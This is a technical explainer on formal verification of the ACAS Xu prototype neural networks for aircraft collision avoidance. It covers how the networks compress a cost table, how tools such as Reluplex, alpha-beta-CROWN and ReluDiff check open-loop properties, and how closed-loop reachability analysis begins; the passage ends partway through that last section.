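# Failures That Formal Verification Finds in Neural Network Controllers

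## The collision avoidance table and the networks that compress it

A neural network controller steers a machine by taking in measurements of the machine's situation at regular intervals and outputting the next command. Formal verification searches mathematically through every permitted input, or every situation the machine can get into, and either proves that a stated safety property always holds or finds a specific case that violates it. Simulation, the more common method, covers only the cases that somebody runs.

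Researchers have tried formal verification most often on a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) describes these networks as among the most widely used benchmarks for checking what a network does in a single run. The networks replace a very large table of numbers, and their failures are hard to understand without knowing roughly what the table contains and how closely the networks match it.

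### From hand-written rules to a table of costs

Collision avoidance is the last of several safeguards against mid-air collisions. Airspace design and flight plans separate traffic in advance (eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes, westbound aircraft at even ones), and air traffic controllers separate it during the flight. The onboard collision avoidance system matters when these have failed, mostly in the final minute before a collision. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is on course to collide, issues an instruction to manoeuvre, called an advisory. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the one it has to avoid is called the intruder.

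Two mid-air collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986, led the United States to require a collision avoidance system on large aircraft. Today it requires TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose logic consists of hand-written if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), describes the main steps. TCAS extends both aircraft's flight paths in a straight line at constant speed. If the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation.

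The review estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both carry it and follow its advisories. But its rules rely on a single prediction of how the aircraft will move, and they can do badly when the aircraft behave differently. The review names this as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction conflicted with the TCAS advisory. Denser traffic also brought more nuisance alerts, and engineers found the rules hard to repair because changing one can shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.

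ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, replaces the rules with a table. For each state of an encounter, which includes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, the table holds a score for every available advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Updating the logic means replacing the table.

The designers compute these costs by modeling an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for sequential decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of a set of states, a set of advisories, the probability that a given advisory in one state leads to each possible next state, and a set of penalties. The probabilities allow for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot whose response time varies. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory each carries a smaller one so that the system does not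 alert unnecessarily.

Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards in time. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision, where the outcome is plain. One step earlier, for each state and each advisory, it takes the states that could follow and averages their costs, weighted by probability. In symbols, with s for the state, a for the advisory and s′ for the next state:

cost(s, a) = penalty(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest cost available in s′)

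The result goes into the table and is used to calculate the step before it. In certain states just before a collision, the table's optimal choice is to give no advisory, because no manoeuvre can still prevent the collision.

Sensors are imperfect, so the system cannot determine the exact state in flight. It assigns weights to a few possible states and compares the advisories by their weighted average cost. The size of the costs therefore matters as well as their order, which later limited how engineers could train a network to replace the table.

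### What ACAS Xu takes in and puts out

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Many of these cannot climb or descend as briskly as an airliner, so ACAS Xu adds turns to the vertical advisories. The 45 networks replace only the part that handles turns, its horizontal logic, which has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Operating range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
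| θ | direction to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ (tau) | time until loss of vertical separation | seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five advisories |

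The system issues one of five advisories. Clear of conflict means no turn is necessary. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3.0. The system chooses again every second. Beyond 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles), the advisory is always clear of conflict.

Turning doesn't change an aircraft's altitude, so the designers reduced the vertical part of the encounter to one number, tau, which is the time in seconds until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated. If they fly at the same altitude, tau is zero. The previous advisory is also an input, to encourage consistency by letting the table penalize a left turn that immediately follows a right turn.

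The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision, according to an estimate in the review by Katz and colleagues. Engineers still count NMACs because they can then treat each aircraft as a point. The usual safety score, the risk ratio, compares the probability of an NMAC with and without the system.

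### Why engineers wanted a smaller table

The horizontal logic has seven inputs, so its grid is very large, and dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of numbers for it. Engineers shrank the table by a factor of 180 by removing some of the grid points wherever neighbouring costs vary smoothly. The smaller table has 120 million states with five costs each, or 600 million numbers, which take up a little over 2 GB.

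That is small for a modern computer. But as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so a system that runs on existing hardware has a great advantage. There is no formal size limit, but they estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

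*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) had compared a neural network with a method called origami compression, which folds the table along its left-right symmetry and merges nearly identical parts. The 2018 paper added decision trees, which sort the states through a long series of yes-or-no thresholds. The natural measure of success is how often the compressed version's best advisory differs from the table's.

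| Representation | Size | States with a changed best advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Origami, strictest setting | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| Origami, loosest setting | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | over 6% |
| One neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% |

The network was the only candidate to combine a small size with a low error rate. Some later papers give its size as 5 MB, but that is the size of the text file that stores its 600,000 parameters, which occupy 2.4 MB in memory. Its error rate of 2.07% still amounts to errors at about 2.5 million of the 120 million states, and that count covers only the points of the grid. Between those points, a table lookup takes the nearest entry, whereas a network computes a new value for every input. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) acknowledge in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that a network is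 a complicated continuous function whose outputs are difficult to predict.

### How a small error changes a decision

A network of this type passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and applies a ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer gives five numbers, which estimate the costs of the five advisories. Training adjusts the weights until the estimates come close to the table's entries at all 120 million states. This is a regression problem: the target is the cost itself, and the advisory follows from comparing the estimates. (The two compression papers mostly write the entries as scores, of which the highest wins. In the networks that verification researchers examine the lowest wins, and the difference is one of sign.)

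The usual way to train for regression is to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between estimate and target. It gives accurate costs on the whole, but it is indifferent to the order of the advisories, and in many states the best and second-best costs lie close together. Suppose that in some state the table gives clear of conflict a cost of 10.0 and weak right a cost of 10.4. Clear of conflict wins by 0.4. Now let the network overestimate the first cost by 0.3 and underestimate the second by 0.3:

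| | Table | Error | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 10.0 | +0.3 | 10.3 |
| Weak right | 10.4 | −0.3 | 10.1 |

Weak right now has the lower cost, so the aircraft turns. Each estimate is off by only 3% and the two errors average to zero, but the advisory still changes. In general, the advisory changes whenever the two errors together move the costs towards each other by more than the gap between them. Here that movement is 0.6 and the gap is 0.4. If the signs of the errors had been reversed, the network would have computed 9.7 and 10.7, and the advisory would not have changed, even though the squared error is the same.

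The team's remedy was an asymmetric loss, an error measure that charges more for the dangerous direction. In terms of costs, the dangerous errors are an overestimate for the best advisory and an underestimate for any of the others. The loss for one state is

loss = Σ w × (estimated cost − table cost)²

where the sum runs over the five advisories and w is 1 for a harmless error, some larger factor k for an underestimate of a rival advisory, and 4k for an overestimate of the best one. The four is there because each state has four rivals and only one best advisory. In the example, the errors that flip the decision now add up to 0.45k (0.36k + 0.09k), and the same errors with opposite signs to 0.18. Training therefore pushes the network towards mistakes that leave the decision alone.

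The network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories with the asymmetric loss, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary squared error. The team could have trained the network only to name the best advisory, as a classifier does, but then it would have had no costs to average over the weighted states that represent uncertain sensor data.

Between 6% and 10% of turn advisories still change, well above the overall figure of 2.07%. If both figures describe the same network, turns make up at most about a third of the grid, and the many easy states where clear of conflict is the right advisory lower the average. The loss also protects only the top-ranked advisory. In the 2016 paper, Julian and colleagues found that the order of the best two advisories differed from the table's in 23.83% of states, and the order of all five in 37.94%. These differences matter little as long as the system acts only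 on the network's first choice, but they matter more if anything else, such as a second intruder, affects which advisory is chosen.

### Forty-five networks in place of one

The single network was small but took about 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The system has one second to choose an advisory and may face up to 30 intruders, each with several possible states to evaluate, so it may have to run the network hundreds of times on old hardware. Removing connections from the network did not save enough time, and removing 60% of them doubled the errors.

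The team succeeded by splitting the training data by previous advisory (five values) and tau (nine values in the grid) and training a separate small network on each of the 45 combinations. Each state needs only one network, and the array ran slightly faster than the table. Previous advisory and tau select the network, so they are not among its inputs, and each network has five inputs and five outputs.

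*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017), an early verification study, numbers the networks by previous advisory and then by tau, and later work follows this numbering. The advisories are, in order, clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the values of tau are 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. The network N₂,₃ therefore applies after a weak left advisory when tau is 5 seconds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists 50 instead of 40, probably by mistake, since Bak's later paper with Sheikhi has 40.

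Each of these networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all. Katz and colleagues count eight layers because they include the input and output layers. The layer sizes imply 13,305 parameters per network and 598,725 for the array, almost exactly as many as in the single network it replaced.

The advisory that one network produces helps determine which of the 45 networks runs in the next second, and the choice also changes as tau counts down. According to Sheikhi and Bak, selecting the network by the last advisory helps prevent chattering, a rapid switching back and forth between advisories, because each network can favor the advisory already in force. When the aircraft are at equal altitude, tau stays at zero and only five networks are used. All other encounters may involve many of the networks. The only information passed from one network to the next is the last advisory.

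### Where the fit was poor

The first version of the array did worse than the table in simulation. Over 10 million encounters, Julian and colleagues measured an NMAC probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ for the array, about a quarter higher than the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. They then looked for the states that the networks represented badly and found a pattern.

The table adds a penalty to the cost of "clear of conflict" to stop the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty applies when the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both flew straight on. Most penalties in the table spread to neighbouring states during dynamic programming, which produces gentle slopes. This one cannot spread, because as soon as the system issues "clear of conflict", the previous advisory is no longer a turn and the penalty disappears. On a map of the costs centred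 on the ownship, the penalty is a long band with sharp edges. Far from the ownship, the cost of "clear of conflict" is close to zero outside the band and at least 15 inside it.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can approximate a jump only with a very steep slope, which takes up many of its units. The small networks did not produce a slope steep enough and reproduced the band poorly, especially far from the ownship. Because the same weights serve every input, the errors spread to the rest of the map. Inside the band, an alert is under way and the aircraft are still on course for a close pass, so if a network sets the cost of the clear-of-conflict advisory too low there, the alert may stop while the danger remains.

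The penalty depends only on simple geometry, and this allowed a neat repair. The team removed it from the training data, let the networks learn the smoother costs that remained, and had ordinary code add it back afterwards. The code needs the closest distance between the two straight paths. With the ownship at the origin and flying along the x-axis, the intruder moves relative to it at

dx = v_int cos ψ − v_own and dy = v_int sin ψ

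and the time to closest approach is

t = −(ρ cos θ · dx + ρ sin θ · dy) / (dx² + dy²)

The value of t determines the intruder's position at that moment, and therefore its distance. The fit improved everywhere, even close to the ownship, and the NMAC probability fell to 1.564 × 10⁻⁴.

The networks still reversed their turns more often than the table did, because of the asymmetric loss. ACAS Xu adjusts the costs of advisories during flight with "online costs", for example by raising the costs of clear of conflict and weak turns after a strong turn. An adjustment changes the advisory only if it exceeds the gap in cost between the best advisory and the next best. The asymmetric loss had widened that gap by rewarding errors on the safe side, so the adjustments had little effect on the networks' advisories. The team then trained the networks using the best advisory after online costs are applied,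 which lowered the NMAC probability to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, marginally better than the table's. Reversals remained somewhat more frequent, with a probability of 0.0314 against the table's 0.0270.

These results explain why the networks looked like a serious option. They do not automatically apply to the networks that verification researchers have studied, because those have 50 units in each layer and the small networks in the 2018 paper have 45. Katz and colleagues describe the 45 networks in their study as an early prototype, and Bak and Tran use the same words in their title. These prototypes are not the standardised ACAS Xu. The version of ACAS X that the standards bodies adopted looks up its costs in a table, and the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues mentions neural compression only as a line of research. A failure in the prototype networks is therefore evidence about this way of building a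 controller, but it is little evidence about the equipment that aircraft carry.

### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

To verify a controller, someone must first write down what it must do. An open-loop property applies to a single run of a single network and requires the output to meet a certain condition whenever the inputs lie in a certain region. In one example from Katz and colleagues, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's is at least 960 ft/s. In this region, the advisory "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest cost.

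A closed-loop property concerns the whole system over time, including the motion of the aircraft. The obvious one is that no NMAC ever occurs. Bak and Tran make this precise as follows. The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, the networks choose an advisory every second, the ownship turns accordingly, and at no later point may the distance be below 500 ft while tau is zero. (The networks have no altitude input, so tau takes the place of the 100 ft of vertical distance.)

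A network can satisfy an open-loop property and still fail to prevent an NMAC. In the head-on example, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more and meet in less than a second. A strong turn in that time shifts the ownship sideways by roughly 20 ft. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC will follow even if the network satisfies the property at every point of the region. Any action that could have prevented it had to come many seconds earlier, probably from a different network. Conversely, a wrong advisory given when the aircraft are miles apart may violate an open-loop property but cause nothing worse than a needless turn.

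Most of the work has nevertheless gone into open-loop properties. They leave out the aircraft's motion and the switching between networks, so the question is about one fixed function with five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

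## Searching a single network for wrong advisories

An open-loop property has to hold at every point of a region, and a region contains infinitely many points, so testing alone can never establish it. Verification programs instead search for a point that breaks the property. They set up the search as four groups of conditions that must all hold at once:

- each input lies within its permitted range;
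- each unit's weighted sum follows from the values in the layer before it;
- each ReLU's output follows from its input;
- the output violates the property.

If some set of numbers meets all the conditions, the input values in it are a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. Otherwise, the property holds throughout the region. Researchers label a violated property SAT, because the conditions are satisfiable, and a proved one UNSAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention at the field's annual contest, where the organisers read every specification as the definition of a counterexample.

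In the head-on example, clear of conflict must never have the lowest cost. A violation is a case where its cost is no higher than any of the other four, which gives four linear inequalities that must all hold. If a property instead requires a strong right turn, any one of the other four advisories can violate it, so the program has to search four alternatives.

All these conditions are linear except the ReLUs, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, handles large numbers of linear conditions quickly. Each ReLU adds two possible cases, because its output equals either its input or zero. Most of the effort in neural network verification goes into handling these cases efficiently.

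### A network with three units

The following function is a small network with one input, three ReLUs and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.50) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.51) + ReLU(x − 0.52)

Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 and f must never exceed 0.005. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets 0 every time. But f has a narrow spike between 0.50 and 0.52, which all eleven tests miss.

Case splitting finds the spike. A ReLU is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, f is a plain linear function. Three ReLUs allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Four of these are impossible. For example, the unit with the threshold 0.51 cannot be active while the unit with the threshold 0.50 is inactive, because x would have to be above 0.51 and below 0.50 at the same time. The other four cover the whole range:

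| Thresholds of the active units | Range of x | f(x) | Where f(x) exceeds 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 0.50 | 0 | nowhere |
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.51 | x − 0.50 | above 0.505 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.52 − x | below 0.515 |
| all three | 0.52 to 1 | 0 | nowhere |

The property fails for every x between 0.505 and 0.515. The peak value of f is 0.01, twice the limit, at x = 0.51. If the limit had been 0.02, checking the same four cases would have proved the property.

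### Splitting only where necessary

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is too many for any computer to check one by one. In the Reluplex study, Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof uses ReLUs to build logical operations. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is a logical "or", because it equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network made of many such pieces can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a hard logic problem, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT fast.

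Verification is hard in the worst case, but it can still be feasible for some networks. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with at most about 20 hidden units. Reluplex reached 300 by splitting lazily, meaning that it split a ReLU only after other ways of dealing with it had failed.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear conditions. Simplex starts with trial values that satisfy all the equations but may lie outside their permitted ranges. It moves one out-of-range value back into range and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It repeats this until every value is in range or until one cannot be brought back, in which case no solution exists. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output not to match the input. It then corrects these mismatches step by step,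 as simplex does with out-of-range values.

In the three-unit network, for example, this can avoid splitting altogether. Suppose the program searches for an output of at least 0.006, starting at x = 0, where all three ReLUs output 0.

1. The output f is 0, which is too low. The program raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.006, which makes f equal to 0.006.
2. That ReLU is now inconsistent, since its input is still −0.50. The program raises the input to 0.006 as well, which requires x = 0.506.
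3. The inputs of the other two ReLUs become −0.004 and −0.014. Both are negative, so their outputs of 0 are already correct.

Every condition holds, and x = 0.506 is a counterexample. The choice of repair was lucky, though. If the program had raised the output of the third ReLU instead, x would have moved to 0.526. The first two ReLUs would then have had to output 0.026 and 0.016, and f would have dropped back to 0. Repairs can cycle like this, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU. After five repairs to the same ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive.

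Two further techniques reduce the work. The program keeps tightening the range of each variable, and if a ReLU's input can no longer be negative, or no longer be positive, its state is settled without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, all the rest were settled this way. The program also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it undoes the last three at once.

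These measures made Reluplex much faster. The team tested it and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, the best of the others, solved three, and two of the solvers solved none.

### Bounds and smaller regions

Most newer tools begin by calculating limits on the network's output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool that won the 2026 contest does this.

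The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which passes each unit's lowest and highest possible values to the next layer. In the three-unit network, the ReLUs output at least 0 and at most 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 respectively. The upper bound on f is then 0.50 − 2 × 0 + 0.48 = 0.98, and the lower bound is 0 − 2 × 0.49 + 0 = −0.98. Both bounds are correct but far too wide to decide anything, because the true range is 0 to 0.01. The upper bound combines the highest outputs of the first and third units with the lowest output of the second, but all three depend on the same x and can never take those values together.

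Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output satisfies

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's bent graph. For the first and third units of the example, it works out at 0.50x and 0.48x. The second unit enters f with a minus sign, so its lower limit is the one that counts, and together they give

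f(x) ≤ 0.98x − 2α(x − 0.51).

With α = 0.49, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.4998, about half the interval bound. The tool optimises values such as α automatically, and the first letter of its name refers to them.

A bound of 0.4998 still doesn't show whether f stays below 0.005, so the program uses branch and bound, which cuts the input range into pieces and bounds f on each one separately. This helps because fewer ReLUs can change state within a small piece. If the program halves the range at 0.5, all three ReLUs are inactive on the left half and f is exactly 0 there. On the right half, the best linear bound is 0.0196. The program discards the left half and keeps halving the rest. If it also tests the midpoint of each piece it cannot yet discard, it finds at the seventh midpoint, x = 0.5078125, that f is about 0.0078, which is above the 0.005 limit.

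In practice, tools look for counterexamples before they try to prove anything. Li and colleagues describe how alpha-beta-CROWN first follows the network's gradient from many starting points towards a violation, then computes bounds once for the whole region, and then starts to cut the region into pieces. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. The choice of which input to cut also matters. One option is to cut the input with the widest range, and another is to cut the one that contributes most to the bound. The program estimates each input's contribution by multiplying its range by its coefficient in the linear formula.

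Splitting the input space suits ACAS Xu because each network has only five inputs. An image classifier may have thousands, so tools for such networks more often split on the ReLUs.

A method is sound if its "safe" results are always correct, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a real counterexample. Computing bounds in a single pass through the network is sound but incomplete. Reluplex is both sound and complete in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, and the rounding weakens the guarantee.

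### Carrying whole sets through the network

A program can also compute the exact set of outputs. It starts with the set of all permitted inputs and moves it through the network one layer at a time. The weighted sums stretch, rotate and shift the set, which is simple to compute. If a ReLU is active for part of the set and inactive for the rest, the program splits the set at the boundary between them and processes the two parts separately.

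In the three-unit network, the interval from 0 to 1 splits into four parts at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Two parts map to the single output 0, and the other two each map to the outputs from 0 to 0.01. The union of these outputs is the exact range of f. Because each part is still linked to its original inputs, the program can also work backwards and recover the entire interval on which the property fails, from 0.505 to 0.515. This is more useful to an engineer than a single bad point because it gives the size and position of the faulty region.

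Several tools store the parts as star sets, which describe a set by a centre, a few directions and linear limits on how far it extends along them. Two of these tools, nnenum and NNV, took part in the 2026 contest. According to its developers, whose account Ladner and colleagues reproduce, NNV can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs. The number of parts can grow very quickly, so NNV first tries random inputs, then a rough enclosure of the output set, then a tighter one. It computes exact sets only if these steps are inconclusive.

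### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the 45 prototype networks. These properties are still the field's standard test. Each time in the table is the total for all networks on which the check finished, converted from seconds.

| No. | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower: the cost of clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | all 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 h |
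| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the highest cost | the 36 with a turn as previous advisory | violated on 35, proved on 1 | 23.0 h |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: clear of conflict never has the lowest cost | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 h |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship: clear of conflict never has the lowest cost | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 h |
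| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | N₁,₁ | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away and well off the nose: clear of conflict | N₁,₁ | proved | 50.1 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | N₁,₉ | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | N₂,₉ | violated | 11.1 h |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | N₃,₃ | proved | 27.7 h |
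| 10 | Intruder far away after a strong left: clear of conflict | N₄,₅ | proved | 5.5 h |

Counting each network separately gives 171 checks. Of these, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. The 166 that finished took about ten days of computing in total, an average of 88 minutes each.

The times depend heavily on the size of the region. Properties 3 and 4 cover small regions and took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network. The region of property 3 makes up only about one part in 40 million of the five-dimensional input space by volume. Property 7 covers the whole space, including every distance, direction, heading and pair of speeds. A proof of property 7 would rule out strong turns for every input to that network, while the 42 proofs of property 3 rule out one wrong advisory in a tiny region. The number of proved properties is therefore a poor measure of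 how much of the network's behaviour has been checked.

The team also tested local robustness, which can be checked without knowing the right advisory. A network is locally robust at a point if changing the inputs by up to a given amount δ never alters the advisory. At three of five arbitrarily chosen points in one network, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same for δ up to 0.1, the largest value tested. At the other two, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but some change smaller than 0.05 did. The longest check took four hours.

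### Faster tools

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. Within a few years, ReluVal was outperforming it on all the ACAS Xu checks, according to *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020). ReluVal uses intervals whose bounds are written as formulas in the network's inputs.

The 2026 contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks, now with 186 checks, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. The contest allows at most six hours for the whole set, or an average of 116 seconds per check, and a tool scores nothing for a check it leaves undecided. The benchmark once took a computer ten days, though today's machines are much more powerful than those of 2017 and six hours is only the maximum allowed.

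Some of the gain came from the design of the networks. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) observed that networks with many small layers are generally easier to verify than networks with a few large ones. They also noted that the division into 45 small networks, which engineers had chosen to suit old hardware, happened to make verification easier. A designer could make such choices on purpose, perhaps accepting slightly lower accuracy to get a network that a tool can check.

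### Comparing a network with a reduced copy

Engineers may shrink a network further after training to save memory or time, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits or by removing connections. Any earlier proof then applies only to the original network. They could verify the new network from scratch or prove that its outputs never differ much from the original's.

Paulsen and colleagues take the second course, which they call differential verification. Given a network f and an altered copy f′ with the same layout, the aim is to prove that

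|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x in a region. Existing tools did badly at this. Consider the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives ranges of −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so it can only conclude that the difference lies between −4.1 and 4.1. The actual difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1. The problem is so severe that when the team gave ReluVal two identical networks, it could not prove within several hours that their outputs agree.

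The tool, ReluDiff, goes through both networks together, pairing each unit with its counterpart and bounding their difference directly, so similar values cancel before errors build up. If the final bound is too wide, ReluDiff uses the gradients of both networks to choose the split of the input region that is likely to help most. It proved the two identical networks equal in less than a second.

For the main ACAS Xu test, the team cut the weights from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove that this changed no output by 0.05 or more, where outputs range from −0.5 to 0.5. They used the input regions of the ten properties and five later ones. Each proof attempt had a 30-minute limit.

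| Tool | Proved, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| ReluDiff | 123 |
| ReluVal | 69 |
| DeepPoly | 8 |

(The totals for ReluDiff and ReluVal are as published, but the rows of the paper's table add up to one less in each case.) In the region of property 4, ReluDiff took 47 seconds for all 42 networks, while ReluVal took over six hours and left eight undecided. ReluDiff had more trouble with large regions and did not decide the region of property 7 or that of property 8. These results concern only the difference between the two versions, so they don't show whether either version satisfies the properties.

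A proved gap of 0.05 also doesn't guarantee identical advisories. Two costs can move towards each other by up to 0.1 in total, a tenth of the output scale, so the copy is certain to issue the same advisory only where the original's top advisory leads the others by at least that much. The method also compares only networks of the same layout, so it cannot bound the difference between a network and the table it replaces, which is where compression errors arise.

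### What a violation means

A counterexample proves that the network violates the property, but not whether the network or the property is wrong. The answer differed for the two violated properties in the Reluplex study.

Property 2 covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,948 ft away, more than nine nautical miles, and flies at no more than 60 ft/s while the ownship flies at 1,145 ft/s or more. Even flying straight at each other, the two aircraft would take about 46 seconds to meet, so clear of conflict should surely never be the worst of the five advisories. For 35 of the 36 networks, Reluplex found inputs that make the network rank clear of conflict worst and order a turn instead.

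Katz and colleagues report that this violation of property 2 was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and property 2 applies only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn. The bias is part of the design, since the table itself penalises ending an alert too early. On this view, the property was too strict because the people who wrote it had overlooked something the designers wanted.

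Property 1 has the opposite weakness, because proving it does not rule out any wrong advisory. It covers the same region but only limits the cost of the clear-of-conflict advisory to 1,500, regardless of the other advisories' costs. At least 31 networks satisfy property 1 but violate property 2. In these networks, the cost of clear of conflict stays within the limit but is still the highest of the five at some points in the region. Checking property 1 took 109.6 of the 243.7 hours spent on finished checks, more than any other property.

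Reluplex found a real error when checking property 8. This property applies after a weak left advisory, when about 100 seconds remain until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction. The network should either continue the weak left turn or end the alert, but Reluplex found an input for which the network gives one of the other three advisories. The table gives a different answer for that input, so the network had failed to copy the table. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulation and planned to retrain the network.

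Engineers can use the table to settle such disputes only to the extent that they trust it. The table is the best available standard for judging whether compression has worked, but a network that copies it perfectly also copies its mistakes.

The danger of a real error depends on how much time is left. In the region of property 4, the ownship catches up with the intruder at 200 to 500 ft/s and has between 2 and 6.5 seconds before the distance falls to 500 ft. A strong turn moves it sideways by about 125 ft in the shortest time and about 1,100 ft in the longest, so a wrong "clear of conflict" could change the outcome in some of these encounters and make no difference in others. In the region of property 8, the system will choose an advisory about 100 more times before the aircraft can be at the same altitude, so one wrong turn at the start does harm only if the later advisories fail to make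 up for it.

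## Following whole encounters to a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns one advisory from one network, so none of them limits the combined effect of a series of advisories. An encounter that begins at the edge of the system's range often lasts a minute or more, so the ownship's path depends on a long series of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. A single weak right turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees, but in one encounter described below, the system issued that advisory 47 times in a row, which turned the aircraft through 70 degrees.

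Checking a longer list of network properties would not show that the whole system is safe. In aviation, engineers normally divide a system's safety requirement into a complete specification for each component and check each component against it. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out that engineers usually cannot write such a specification for a neural network, because they have only a set of examples, which gives the right output only at separate points. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore describe the properties in the Reluplex study as mere sanity checks.

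Closed-loop verification therefore combines the networks with a model of how the aircraft move and searches for any permitted start that leads to an NMAC. The search can run forwards from the start of the encounter or backwards from the collision.

### Working forwards from the start

Forward reachability begins with the set of all permitted starting states. It then computes the reachable set, every state the system can be in one second later, and repeats this step for each following second. If no reachable set contains an NMAC, the system is safe.

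The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so most programs replace them with larger, simpler ones, which is called overapproximation. Proofs remain valid because if the larger set contains no NMAC, the exact set contains none either. But an NMAC in the larger set may lie in the part that the program added.

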